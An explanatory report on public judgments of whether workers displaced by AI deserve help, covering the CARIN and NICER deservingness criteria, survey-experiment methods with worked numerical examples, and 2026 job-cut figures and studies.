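# Public Judgments of Deservingness Toward Workers Displaced by AI

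## What is being judged, and how researchers measure it

Deservingness is the judgment that a person ought to receive help from others or from the state. Social scientists have studied for decades how people judge whether pensioners, the sick and the unemployed deserve help. They now also study judgments about displaced workers, who lose their jobs because an employer moves, automates or ends the work, not because of misconduct. Displacement by AI is a newer case that the research does not yet fully cover. Most of the survey experiments describe robots or automation in general, and people's views about a welder replaced by a robot arm may not carry over to a copywriter replaced by a chatbot.

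Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists the plan in a review of that month's American job cuts, and the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), adds that the company means to do it through automation. Ruth, an invented worker at an invented firm with a similar plan, is 52 and has scheduled deliveries for nineteen years. Her employer buys an AI system to draft the schedules, keeps two of its nine schedulers to check the drafts, and lays off the other seven, including Ruth. People who hear her story can disagree about three separate things.

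Fault means how far people hold the worker responsible for losing her job. Ruth did nothing wrong at work, but some people may still blame her. One neighbour may know that she turned down a course on the new system that the company offered two years earlier. Another may think that anyone with a desk job should have seen this coming.

Blame is the share of responsibility that falls on someone other than the worker, whether the employer, the company that built the AI system, the government, or foreign competitors whose low prices pushed the employer to replace the worker. A person who thinks technical change is beyond anyone's control can consistently find Ruth faultless and blame nobody else.

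People also judge who has a responsibility to help Ruth, whoever caused her loss. They can want the state to help a family whose house was ruined by a flood, even though nobody caused the flood. Similarly, one neighbour may blame Ruth's employer but want taxpayers to support her because the firm is nearly bankrupt. Another may blame no one but want the employer to pay because it keeps the savings.

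A survey that asks only "should Ruth get help?" cannot distinguish these judgments. A "no" might come from someone who thinks she brought it on herself, or from someone who sympathizes with her but thinks her family should provide. Institutions separate the judgments more sharply than people do in conversation. American unemployment insurance covers workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains, so Ruth's claim depends partly on whether she was at fault, but not on whether her employer acted morally. Fault is also only one part of deservingness, which researchers usually judge by five criteria known as CARIN (control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need).

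### How many jobs, and what the public expects

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, employers named AI for 38,579 cuts that month, which was 40 per cent of all cuts and the highest figure on record, compared with 54,836 in the whole of 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that the monthly number had dropped to 1,265 by October. In November it rose to 20,992, or 28 per cent of all cuts. That brought the total to 142,393 for the year so far, a fifth of all announced cuts, and to 214,218 since 2023, according to 中财网, which cited the firm's latest report.

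More kinds of employers now cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in a statement that they include consumer-products makers and insurers, whereas earlier they were mostly technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). All of this evidence comes from the United States. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare across the G7, found no comparable series in the other six countries.

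Challenger's count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out. Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in *What is really happening to jobs?*, suspect that some firms that cite AI are really freeing up cash to invest in AI, or cutting people they over-hired in the pandemic. Such counts also leave out some job losses. Goldman Sachs keeps a separate tally of announced layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which stood at 208,000 for May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg notes that this tally misses firms that freeze hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. Challenger's count has the same gap because it also rests on announced cuts. It is still useful for studying public judgment, since the employer's stated reason is often the only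 one the public hears.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and found no economy-wide displacement. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. They call the pattern descriptive and not causal, because it shrinks once they account for education and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. SIEPR also points to reassuring national figures, in which unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and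 by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

In the payroll study, most of the youth gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. A 23-year-old who never got the job isn't a displaced worker in the sense above. No employer dismissed her, so there is no obvious culprit, and she often lacks the earnings record that unemployment insurance requires. A survey story about someone like Ruth doesn't measure how the public judges people in her position.

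US adults expect, on balance, that AI will speed up economic growth but not create more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) presents the first Axios-CivicScience AI Sentiment Index, which the news outlet Axios and the polling firm CivicScience built from an online survey of more than 7,300 US adults between 1 and 26 October 2026. The index combines six measures into a score from 0 to 100, and October's score was 41.8, on the negative side. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on creating more jobs. None of the six measures concerns who should be helped, but people who expect a larger economy and fewer job openings have at least a basis for thinking that those who lose out are owed something.

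### What help can consist of

A transition policy is any public measure meant to help workers through technological job loss. Transition policies include compensation, which gives money or services to those who lose out, and prevention, which stops or slows the technological change.

Unemployment benefit, the compensation that already exists, replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. In the United States the limit is 26 weeks in most states and only 12 in Florida. According to Equitable Growth, Congress never designed it to retrain anyone or to cushion a lasting change in the structure of work. Wage insurance helps a worker who finds a new job at lower pay. If Ruth earned $60,000 and now earns $44,000, a scheme that covers half the gap would pay her $8,000 a year for a set period, but it would pay nothing if she found no job. Retraining programmes pay for courses and sometimes for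 living costs during them. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of need, work or fault, so nobody has to decide whether Ruth deserves it.

Taxes on AI or automation can serve either purpose, because they raise money for those who lose and make replacing people more expensive. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes two proposals from Senate progressives. Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure such as data centres, and Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies to create a national wealth fund. Limits on automation are a direct form of prevention. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has called for guarantees that adopting AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and the union National Nurses United insists that hospitals introduce no technology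 affecting patient care without its approval.

These policies depend on different judgments about Ruth. Unemployment benefit requires that she was not at fault. A tax on AI companies is easiest to defend for someone who blames those companies, or who at least thinks that whoever gains should pay. So a finding of strong sympathy for displaced workers does not establish support for any particular policy.

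### One story with one detail changed

Asking people directly what moves them works poorly, because people are not very good at knowing it and some reasons are embarrassing to admit. A vignette experiment gets round this. It is a survey in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short story and answer the same questions. With Ruth it would go like this:

1. The researchers write a paragraph about her: age, job, years of service, how she lost the position.
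2. They pick one detail to vary, say the training course. In version A she took it, and in version B she turned it down. Every other word stays the same.
3. A computer assigns each respondent to A or B at random. No respondent sees both, or knows that another version exists.
4. Everyone answers identical questions, for example how much the government should help Ruth, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as much as possible).
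5. The researchers subtract the average answer in one group from the average in the other.

Random assignment justifies the subtraction. With enough respondents, the two groups contain about the same mix of conservatives, union members and people who have lost a job themselves. The course is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so it must account for any gap in the averages larger than chance would produce.

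Even when every other word stays the same, readers may imagine different workers because they fill in what a story leaves out. Suppose the researchers vary the cause instead, so that an AI system replaces the worker in one version and a robot does in the other, and the story doesn't mention her occupation. Many readers will picture an office in the first case and a factory floor in the second. The difference in answers then mixes feelings about AI with feelings about office workers. Stating the worker's occupation, pay and age in both versions removes most of this problem, but the result then holds only for that kind of worker.

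### Choosing between two workers

A vignette experiment can vary only a few details, because each new combination needs its own group of respondents. A conjoint experiment can vary more of them at once. Respondents see two workers side by side in a table, with rows for features such as age, occupation, children, savings and cause of job loss, each filled in at random. They pick the worker who should have priority for help, then usually do the same for several more pairs.

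The standard summary of such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto set out in 2014. It is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one feature changes. In an invented example, 600 respondents each see one pair of profiles and choose one worker, which gives 1,200 profiles and 600 choices. Only two features vary.

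| Training course | Children | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took it | Two | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| Took it | None | 300 | 144 | 48% |
| Turned it down | Two | 300 | 138 | 46% |
| Turned it down | None | 300 | 102 | 34% |

Pooling the rows gives the AMCE of taking the course. Workers who took it appeared 600 times and won 216 + 144 = 360 times, or 60 per cent. Workers who turned it down also appeared 600 times and won 138 + 102 = 240 times, or 40 per cent. The AMCE is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, with "turned it down" as the baseline. With this many respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about 5 points either way.

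The 20-point AMCE is an average across workers with and without children. Taking the course adds 26 points for a worker with two children (72 against 46) and only 14 for a worker with none (48 against 34). If the researchers had given children to one worker in ten instead of one in two, the 14 would have weighed more and the AMCE would have been smaller, even if the public held the same opinions. When only one worker in a pair had taken the course, that worker must have won about 70 per cent of the time to produce these counts. This is higher than the 60 per cent that a 20-point gap might suggest, because in about half the pairs both workers took the course or both turned it down, so the course could not affect the choice.

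A more basic limit is that a forced choice between two profiles shows which worker respondents favor, but not whether they think either should get help. Suppose Ann thinks every laid-off worker should get two years of full pay, and Ben thinks none should get anything. If both pick the worker who took the course, their answers are identical. In this design, the average profile wins exactly half the time, whether the public agrees with Ann or with Ben.

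That is why researchers add rating scales. After choosing, the respondent also rates each worker separately, perhaps from 0 to 10, or names a monthly benefit for each. Ann might rate the two workers 10 and 9, while Ben rates them 1 and 0. The gap is the same, but the levels are far apart, and the level is what matters for whether a benefit should exist at all. Ratings, however, don't force respondents to favor one worker over another, so someone in a kind mood can give every worker an 8 and hide a preference that a forced choice would have revealed. Asking for both a choice and ratings makes up for the weakness of each.

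### Reading the size of an effect

Experimenters report results in two kinds of unit. The first, percentage points, suits yes-or-no outcomes. If 50 per cent of one group and 58 per cent of the other say the government should help Ruth, the effect is 8 points. This is also a 16 per cent increase, since 8 is 16 per cent of 50, and news stories sometimes print that larger number. An 8-point rise from 46 per cent turns a minority into a majority, but the same rise from 80 per cent changes little in politics.

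Researchers need a different measure for answers on scales, because half a point is a bigger difference on a 1-to-5 scale than on a 0-to-10 scale. They divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual answers from the average. If the groups average 5.5 and 5.0 and the standard deviation is 2.5, the effect is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. That is noticeable, but the two groups still overlap almost completely. The same half-point counts as 0.4 standard deviations in a population whose answers are only half as spread out, so comparing effects across countries in standard deviations can reflect differences in how much people disagree with one another.

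Many results in this field are null, meaning the researchers cannot distinguish the effect from zero. Which effects a null result rules out depends on the sample size. With 500 people reading each version, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.12 standard deviations either way, so an estimate of 0.02 is compatible with anything from −0.10 to 0.14. That rules out an effect of 0.3, which would be large for a change of a few words, but not an effect of 0.1. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

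Labour economists face a version of the same problem in real data. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no decline in payroll linked to AI exposure through the first quarter of 2026, but notes that a slow effect and no effect would look the same in payroll data this early.

Survey experiments can also find no average effect for reasons that a larger sample won't fix. If the cause of the layoff raises sympathy among left-wing respondents and lowers it equally among right-wing ones, the average effect is zero even though the cause matters to nearly everyone. If respondents skim the story and miss the cause, the experiment hasn't tested its effect, so careful researchers ask afterwards why the worker lost her job. And if the comparison story gives no cause, readers in 2026 may well assume it was AI, so both groups have in effect read the same story.

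## The five criteria people use to decide who deserves help

When a survey story leaves gaps, readers tend to look for the same few facts. In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot went through earlier studies of how the public sees people in need and concluded that five criteria lay behind its judgments. Their initials later gave researchers the name CARIN. Van Oorschot (2016), in *A szociális Európa különbözősége*, the Hungarian translation of an article from 2006, restates them in roughly these terms (the examples are invented):

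- Control: people who brought their need on themselves deserve less. A man who resigned on a whim gets less sympathy than one whose factory closed.
- Attitude: people who are likeable, grateful and compliant deserve more. A claimant who thanks the caseworker does better than one who complains about the forms.
- Reciprocity: people who have contributed, or who probably will, deserve more. A retired nurse has a claim that a student has yet to earn.
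- Identity: people who seem like "one of us" deserve more. A neighbour usually counts for more than a newcomer from abroad.
- Need: people who are worse off deserve more. A mother of three with no savings has a stronger claim than a man with a paid-off house.

Van Oorschot thinks control, meaning how responsible people are for their own hardship, matters most, followed by identity. Drawing on the sociologist Abram de Swaan, he also argues that if the public holds people fully responsible for their hardship, no amount of need or past contribution will make them seem deserving.

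### Who comes first and who comes last

Van Oorschot's 2000 study used a 1995 Dutch national survey that covered 29 groups of people in need. Respondents ranked immigrants as the least deserving. In *Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness* (2005), he argued that this was to be expected because the public will tend to judge immigrants unfavourably on all five criteria. Respondents who were older, less educated, lower in socio-economic position and further to the right distinguished most sharply between groups, though income by itself made no difference. Van Oorschot argues that people in weaker positions do this, even though they are more likely to need help themselves, because they have the most to lose if the money goes to people who don't need it.

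The European ranking comes from the European Values Study of 1999 and 2000, which asked people how concerned they were about the living conditions of four groups in their country, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Among 28,894 respondents in 23 countries, concern was highest for the old, almost as high for the sick and disabled, clearly lower for the unemployed and lowest for immigrants. This order held across countries and social groups. The American scholar Richard Coughlin had found a similar order in 1980 when he compared polls from several rich countries. The ranking also roughly matches the order in which governments introduced welfare programmes from the late nineteenth century on.

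Concern about a group's living conditions is not quite a judgment that the group deserves help, since people might worry most about whichever group they think the state neglects. Van Oorschot replies that the old and the sick get the best protection in every European welfare state and still attract the most concern, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people worried most about neglected groups.

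To measure how much people distinguish between groups, he added up the differences between every pair of a person's four answers. Someone equally concerned about everyone scores 0, and the maximum is 16. The average was 4.8. A respondent who answers 5 for the old and the sick but 4 for the unemployed and immigrants scores 4, so the average European distinguished between the groups without dismissing any of them. Scores were higher in countries that were poorer, had lower unemployment, or had less trust in other people and institutions. They were unrelated to how much a country spent on welfare or what type of welfare state it had.

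Displaced workers fall into the third group, but the average for "the unemployed" combines people whom respondents judge differently. Even in Sweden, surveys find that respondents suspect some unemployed people of not wanting to work. Respondents judge older or disabled unemployed people more deserving than the unemployed in general. The link with the unemployment rate suggests that circumstances also matter. When many people lose their jobs at once, it is harder to believe that each of them is to blame, and respondents know more of them personally.

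### Why effort outweighs ideology

Psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory explains why control matters so much. When people meet someone in need, they ask whether the person could have controlled the cause. If not, they feel sympathy and want to help, but if so, they hold the person responsible, get angry and tend to refuse. A student who missed lectures because she was in hospital will probably be able to borrow someone's notes, while one who was at the beach may not, even though both need the same notes.

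The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark applied this idea to politics. In *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (2014), Petersen describes a "deservingness heuristic", a rule of thumb that lets people judge quickly on little information by asking whether recipients are making an effort to get by on their own. In *Who Deserves Help?* (2012), Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues found in four studies across two cultures that perceived effort drives compassion and anger, which in turn drive opinions on welfare independently of ideology.

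Weiner asks how the need arose, while Petersen asks about the person's motives, including what they are doing now. The two answers can differ for a displaced worker. Ruth, the 52-year-old scheduler whose employer replaced her with an AI system, did not cause her layoff, but she may or may not be looking for work.

In *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues tested the heuristic on Danes in 2006. They drew a random sample of 2,043 people for telephone interviews and analysed 1,272 answers. Each respondent heard about one person on social welfare benefits, Denmark's means-tested aid for people with no other income, and then said whether "activation requirements", such as compulsory job training, should be stricter for that person. A web survey of about 500 Danes repeated the experiment and added a version with no details about the person.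 The averages below run from 0 to 1, and higher numbers mean more opposition to stricter requirements.

| Person described | Telephone survey | Web survey |
|---|---|---|
| A person (no details) | not asked | 0.53 |
| A young man | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| A woman in her fifties | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| A woman in her fifties with a work-related injury | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| An aged man who has worked all his life | 0.79 | 0.82 |

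The order is the same in both surveys, and changing a few words moved the telephone average by more than half the scale. But the young man and the aged man differ in both age and work history, and some respondents may have opposed job training for an old man because they thought it pointless rather than because they thought he deserved help. The cleanest comparison is between the two women, who differ only in the injury. The injury added 0.15 in the telephone survey but only 0.04 in the web survey, too little to distinguish from chance with about 100 people reading each version.

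Political values mattered mainly when people lacked clear cues about the recipient. Petersen and Slothuus's team measured egalitarianism with questions about taxing high incomes, state control of business and equal economic conditions. Egalitarian Danes were more lenient than others towards the young man, but egalitarianism made no difference for the injured woman or the aged man. In the web survey, among people who found it very hard to picture the recipient, support was 0.37 higher for the most egalitarian respondents than for the least egalitarian. Among everyone else, the difference was only 0.06.

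That conclusion calls for some caution. In the telephone survey, the overall test of whether values mattered less for some recipients than for others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.095). Almost two-thirds of respondents also completely opposed stricter rules for the elderly man, which left little room for egalitarians to be more generous than anyone else.

An experiment in two countries gives firmer support. In *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, Aarøe and Petersen (2014) describe how about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes read about a man on social welfare and said whether eligibility should be stricter for people like him. One version gave no further information, another said he had always worked, had lost his job through a work injury and was keen to find a new one, and a third called him clearly lazy. With no further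 information, Americans were more sceptical than Danes, but with either description the difference disappeared. Calling a man "clearly lazy" comes close to telling respondents how to judge him, so the experiment is better evidence of how people judge obvious cases than of how they judge ambiguous ones.

Petersen and his co-authors explain all this by evolution. They argue that people who shared food had to avoid being exploited by those who never gave anything back. The experiments don't test that explanation, and people in both countries would give the same answers if they had learned as children that everyone should do their part.

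Other researchers find the heuristic less uniform. *Who Cares If They Need Help?* finds that its influence depends on humanitarianism, the belief that people should help others in need, so a value it supposedly overrides still matters. In *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give money they had earned to recipients with different incomes and levels of effort. When the recipient's effort was clear, most choices fitted a model in which people reward both need and effort, but the weight they gave effort varied from person to person.

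### How researchers measure the criteria, and what critics object to

Most studies before 2020 varied or recorded stand-ins for the criteria, such as age or length of employment, and inferred which criterion people were using. Meuleman, Roosma and Abts (2020), in *Welfare deservingness opinions from heuristic to measurable concept*, built the CARIN deservingness principles scale to ask people about the principles directly. To give an invented example, respondents might rate how far they agree that "people who have paid in for longer should get higher benefits", a statement about reciprocity.

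If such a scale works, answers to two statements about reciprocity should correlate more closely with each other than with answers to a statement about need. Meuleman and his co-authors checked this with data from the Belgian National Election Study and found five distinct dimensions. Different kinds of people favoured different criteria, and each criterion had its own effects on which policies people supported. Two people who both feel sorry for workers displaced by AI may therefore want different policies if one is thinking about need and the other about contributions. A proposal for the thirteenth round of the European Social Survey (2025) includes a validated scale of this kind, which would allow comparisons between countries.

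A scale records the principles people say they hold, but researchers still need experiments to see what people do when faced with a particular person. Identical answers can also mean different things. *Mapping the meanings of welfare deservingness* notes that one person may treat the question as being about money and another as being about cultural values.

The most detailed objection is that the criteria overlap. Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, noted that an unemployed person's job search counted towards both attitude and reciprocity. One earlier study had used job search to measure control, and another had used age to measure both control and reciprocity. If such a study finds an effect, nobody can tell which criterion produced it.

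To solve this, they narrowed the definitions. Control covers only what led to the hardship. Attitude covers only expressions of gratitude ("talk", not "action"). Reciprocity covers past contributions, and a new criterion, effort, covers what the person is doing now. After a pilot with 334 Americans, they ran the same experiment in the United States and Germany in the autumn of 2019, with 360 American and 400 German respondents. Each respondent read eight short descriptions of unemployed men and said what percentage of his old salary each man should receive. The men were all 35 and had earned an average income, and other details varied at random.

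People gave a man benefits worth about ten percentage points less of his old salary if he had resigned instead of being laid off, and made about the same reduction if he wasn't looking for work. On a $60,000 salary, ten points is $6,000 a year. Having paid contributions for eight years instead of one raised the benefit in both Germany and the United States, but four years raised it only in the United States. Germans favoured fellow Germans and Austrians over Italians, Romanians and Moroccans, while Americans treated Mexicans the same as the native-born and gave Canadians less. Having dependants raised the benefit only for a man supporting a partner and three children. Whether the man described benefits as generous aid he was thankful for or as something his taxes had earned made no detectable difference in Germany and a barely detectable one in the United States.

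Knotz and colleagues therefore propose dropping attitude and adding effort, which turns CARIN into NICER (need, identity, control, effort, reciprocity). Adding effort is well supported, since it mattered as much as control. The evidence for dropping attitude is weaker because it rests on one pair of phrases about benefits. A claimant who is rude, or who publicly attacks his former employer, might fare worse than one who merely feels entitled. Their measure of need is also narrow, because it counts dependants but ignores savings, debts and previous income.

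### What the criteria predict for workers displaced by AI

None of these experiments mentioned AI, but researchers have applied the criteria to new cases before. De Coninck (2024) surveyed 13,645 people in nine countries about which migrants deserve to settle in a country, redefining "control" as whether people had chosen to move or had fled. Blum and Kuhlmann, in *Which criteria guide constructions of 'deservingness' in public policy?*, used the criteria to analyse Germany's pandemic rules on containment and vaccination. The predictions below apply the criteria to displaced workers, and a vignette or conjoint experiment could prove any of these predictions wrong.

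Ruth starts well on control because her employer laid her off. In the 2019 experiments, the description "his company had to lay off workers" led to the higher benefit. Those experiments didn't specify why the company was cutting staff, so they don't show whether it helps her further that an AI system took the work.

She could lose sympathy if people believe she could have retrained. She turned down a course on the new system two years before the layoff, which counts against her on control under the recast definitions because it came before the loss and may have contributed to it. The penalty should be smaller than the ten points for resigning, since refusing a course makes a layoff more likely but doesn't cause it by itself. Some respondents will apply a version of this penalty to workers who were never offered a course, on the grounds that everyone has been hearing about AI for years. If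 so, a copywriter who started in 2012 should get more sympathy than one who started in 2025, even if they lose the same job on the same day.

Widespread layoffs should make displaced workers seem more deserving. If van Oorschot's finding about unemployment rates carries over, people will see a scheduler replaced along with fifty thousand others as a victim, but one replaced alone as someone who failed to adapt. Americans' pessimism about whether AI will create jobs should also help displaced workers. One of the two questions that measured deservingness in the Danish web survey was whether the person could get a job if they wanted one, and people who think the jobs are gone will answer no.

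The effort criterion concerns what displaced workers do after a layoff, and AI makes this harder to judge. In 2019, sending five or six applications a week was clearly better than sending none. But if Ruth spends her weeks applying for scheduling jobs that employers are also automating, some people will admire her persistence and others will ask why she isn't training for something else. The criteria don't determine whether applying for these jobs or retraining counts as effort.

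Reciprocity favours workers with long service, such as Ruth, whose nineteen years far exceed the eight that were enough to raise benefits in both Germany and the United States. It works against the American workers aged 22 to 25 whose falling employment Brynjolfsson and colleagues documented, because most of them have paid in for only a few years. Respondents in both Danish surveys also rated the "young man" the least deserving recipient. By these criteria, the public would be least keen to help the workers for whom the evidence of harm is clearest.

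Need should count against people with high past earnings and a degree, because respondents will assume that they have savings and can find other work. Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) directly examine how education relates to deservingness in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*. But in four studies, Delton, Petersen and colleagues (2018) found in *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* that people respond separately to how poor someone is and how suddenly they became poorer, and judge those who have "fallen far" more deserving even when others are worse off.

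A hypothetical software developer earned $150,000 until his firm handed his work to AI agents. He and Ruth now each live on $25,000 a year, so she has lost 58 per cent of her income and he has lost 83 per cent. If respondents know only those figures, his larger loss should win him extra sympathy. If they also learn that he has $300,000 in savings, he will seem less needy in absolute terms and may lose that extra sympathy. It is also unclear how he compares with Ruth on reciprocity, because he has worked for fewer years but may have paid more tax. An experiment that varied only whether a worker was a "high earner" would mix these effects together, and a null result could mean that they had cancelled out.

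Identity depends on who is judging. Office workers will probably identify more with Ruth than with a warehouse worker replaced by a robot, and warehouse workers the reverse. An immigrant who loses the same job as Ruth will probably get less sympathy from most respondents, as in the 2019 experiments. People may also identify more with displaced workers if they feel that the same thing could happen to anyone. In *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, Americans identified more with people receiving pandemic aid than with traditional welfare recipients (average ratings of 3.9 and 3.4) and rated them somewhat higher on contribution (3.4 and 3.1). But the pandemic hit most occupations within weeks and gave nobody time to prepare, while AI is reaching them one at a time, over years, so a nurse or an electrician may not feel that what happened to Ruth could happen to them.

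CARIN and NICER make different predictions about attitude. Suppose Ruth tells a reporter that the company owes her and that she won't be thanking anyone for an unemployment cheque. CARIN predicts that she will lose support, while NICER predicts that she will lose almost none if people know about her nineteen years of work and her job applications. A vignette experiment with two versions of that interview would help decide between them.

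The Danish results also imply that a poll question about "workers who lose their jobs to AI" should divide left and right about as much as welfare in general does, because it gives respondents hardly any cues. The gap should narrow if the question describes Ruth, with her years of service and her layoff, but it may not narrow for every policy. The Danish and American respondents were deciding how strict to be with one person on an existing benefit. A new tax on AI companies also raises the question of who pays, and describing Ruth may do little to bring the two sides together on that.

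## Does it matter that a machine took the job?

The 2019 experiments in Germany and the United States did not specify why the men's company had to cut staff, and the reason could change the judgment in either direction. People may feel sorrier for someone who lost out to a machine, because Ruth could not have drafted schedules as cheaply as software does however hard she worked, and she may never find the same work again. Or they may regard automation as a natural process that gives the people it hurts no special claim to help. Several teams have tested this since 2018, mostly with stories about robots or "new technology". Their results depend on which other kind of job loss they compared technology with, which is why the results can look contradictory.

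### Replaced by a machine, a foreigner or a local

Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) ran the most direct test in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*. They told a nationally representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical worker, randomly varying whether technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker had replaced that person. They then asked how much the worker was at fault and whether respondents supported unemployment benefits.

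Respondents blamed the worker less for losing the job to technology than for losing it to another American. But they also blamed the worker less when the job went to a foreign worker, so the result isn't specific to machines.

A likely explanation is that readers guess at what the story leaves out. If an employer dismisses one local person and hires another at the same wage, the obvious guess is that the first was slow, unreliable or hard to work with. An employer who switches to software, or to a foreign worker on a fifth of the pay, has a motive unrelated to how well the dismissed person did the job. If this explanation is right, the gap reflects suspicion of the worker who lost to a local at least as much as sympathy for the one who lost to a machine. Researchers could test it by adding a sentence to every version saying that the worker had received good reviews each year. The suspicion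 should then fade and most of the gap should close. If the gap stayed the same size, people would have to be reacting to the machine or the foreigner in some other way.

### From fault to support

Werfel and colleagues also found that fault mediated support for unemployment benefits. Mediation means that one thing affects another through a step in between. Here the cause of the job loss changes how much fault people see, and the fault they see changes how much help they favour. The usual way to estimate this has three steps:

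1. Compare average fault scores between the two stories. Call the difference *a*.
2. Among people who read the same story, estimate how much support changes with each extra point of fault. Call this *b*.
3. Multiply them. The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the cause's influence that runs through fault. Whatever remains of the total effect is the direct effect.

In an invented example, the average fault score on a scale from 0 to 10 is 4 when a local worker takes the job and 3 when technology does, so *a* is −1. If each extra point of fault is associated with half a point less support, *b* is −0.5 and the indirect effect is (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5. If the technology story raises support by 0.6 in total, 0.5 of that is the indirect effect through fault, and the remaining 0.1 is the direct effect.

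Random assignment justifies *a*, but it doesn't justify *b*. The researchers decide which story a person reads, while the respondents decide for themselves how much fault to see in it, and people who see a lot of fault differ from other people in many ways. An invented population, half of it lenient and half strict, shows how badly this can go:

| Reader | Who took the job | Fault (0–10) | Support for benefits (0–10) |
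|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Local worker | 3 | 6 |
| Lenient | Technology | 2 | 6 |
| Strict | Local worker | 5 | 4 |
| Strict | Technology | 4 | 4 |

The cause has no effect on support here. Lenient readers answer 6 and strict readers answer 4, whichever story they get. Perceived fault has no effect either, since both kinds of reader see less of it in the technology story but support benefits just as much. The three steps still give *a* = −1, and they give *b* = −1 because, among readers of the same story, the strict ones score two points higher on fault and two points lower on support. The indirect effect is therefore +1, which would mean that the technology story raised support one point by reducing perceived fault. The direct effect must then be −1 for the total to equal its true value of zero.

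Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring strictness, for instance with questions about self-reliance, and holding it constant, but they can only hold constant what they thought to ask about. The influence may also run the other way, since someone who has already decided that the worker should get benefits may call her blameless to be consistent.

Better evidence for the second step comes from experiments that assign fault in the story. In the 2019 experiments, which randomly assigned the descriptions, respondents gave lower benefits to men who had resigned than to men whose company had laid them off. So there is randomised evidence that the cause of job loss changes perceived fault and that fault changes support, but it comes from different surveys. The two results can't be multiplied together, since one is a fault score and the other a share of salary. Werfel and colleagues' account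 is therefore plausible, but how much of the effect runs through fault is still uncertain.

### The unproductive worker and everyone else

In November and December 2018, researchers ran two experiments in an online survey of 3,100 people aged 18 to 64 in the Spanish workforce. By then, automation had cut jobs in Spain's retail banks and some of its factories.

One was a conjoint experiment. Respondents saw two unemployed people and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed income, a monthly payment with no time limit for people with little money. The profiles varied in gender, age, education, income and the reason for losing the job. There were seven possible reasons:

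- illness
- the worker's low productivity
- technology, with robots and software as the examples
- the company moving production to China
- the company moving production to Portugal
- competition from foreign products
- bad management that closed the company

Losing a job to technology rather than for low productivity raised a person's chance of being chosen by about 20 percentage points, roughly the advantage a middle-aged worker had over a young one. But moving production to either country, foreign competition and bad management each raised it by about the same amount. Respondents most favoured people who had lost their jobs through illness.

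The 20-point gap comes almost entirely from a penalty for low productivity, with little bonus for being replaced by a machine. This estimate assumes that the seven reasons for job loss appeared equally often, that profiles citing technology or any of the four other outside causes were each chosen *x* per cent of the time, and that profiles citing low productivity were chosen *x* − 20 per cent of the time. If illness had a 10-point advantage over technology (an invented figure), the seven shares add up to 7*x* − 10. They must also add up to 7 × 50 = 350, because the average profile in a forced choice is chosen half the time, so *x* is about 51. The worker replaced by technology is therefore chosen about 51 per cent of the time, the sick worker 61 and the unproductive worker 31. Any illness advantage from 0 to 20 points keeps *x* between 50 and 53.

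By this measure, Spaniards see a worker who loses a job to technology as an ordinary unemployed person. The number also depends on which reasons for job loss the researchers listed. If they had added "dismissed for theft" and "resigned without notice", respondents would have chosen the worker replaced by technology more often, even with the same opinions.

The researchers had considered reasons to expect a difference. People might be more generous to workers whose jobs moved abroad, because moving production has visible foreign winners. Or they might favor workers replaced by machines, thinking that people with obsolete skills are the least likely to find work again and so have the best case for a payment without a time limit. Respondents favored neither group. Both beliefs may still exist and cancel out, which a survey could check by asking respondents how likely each person was to find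 another job.

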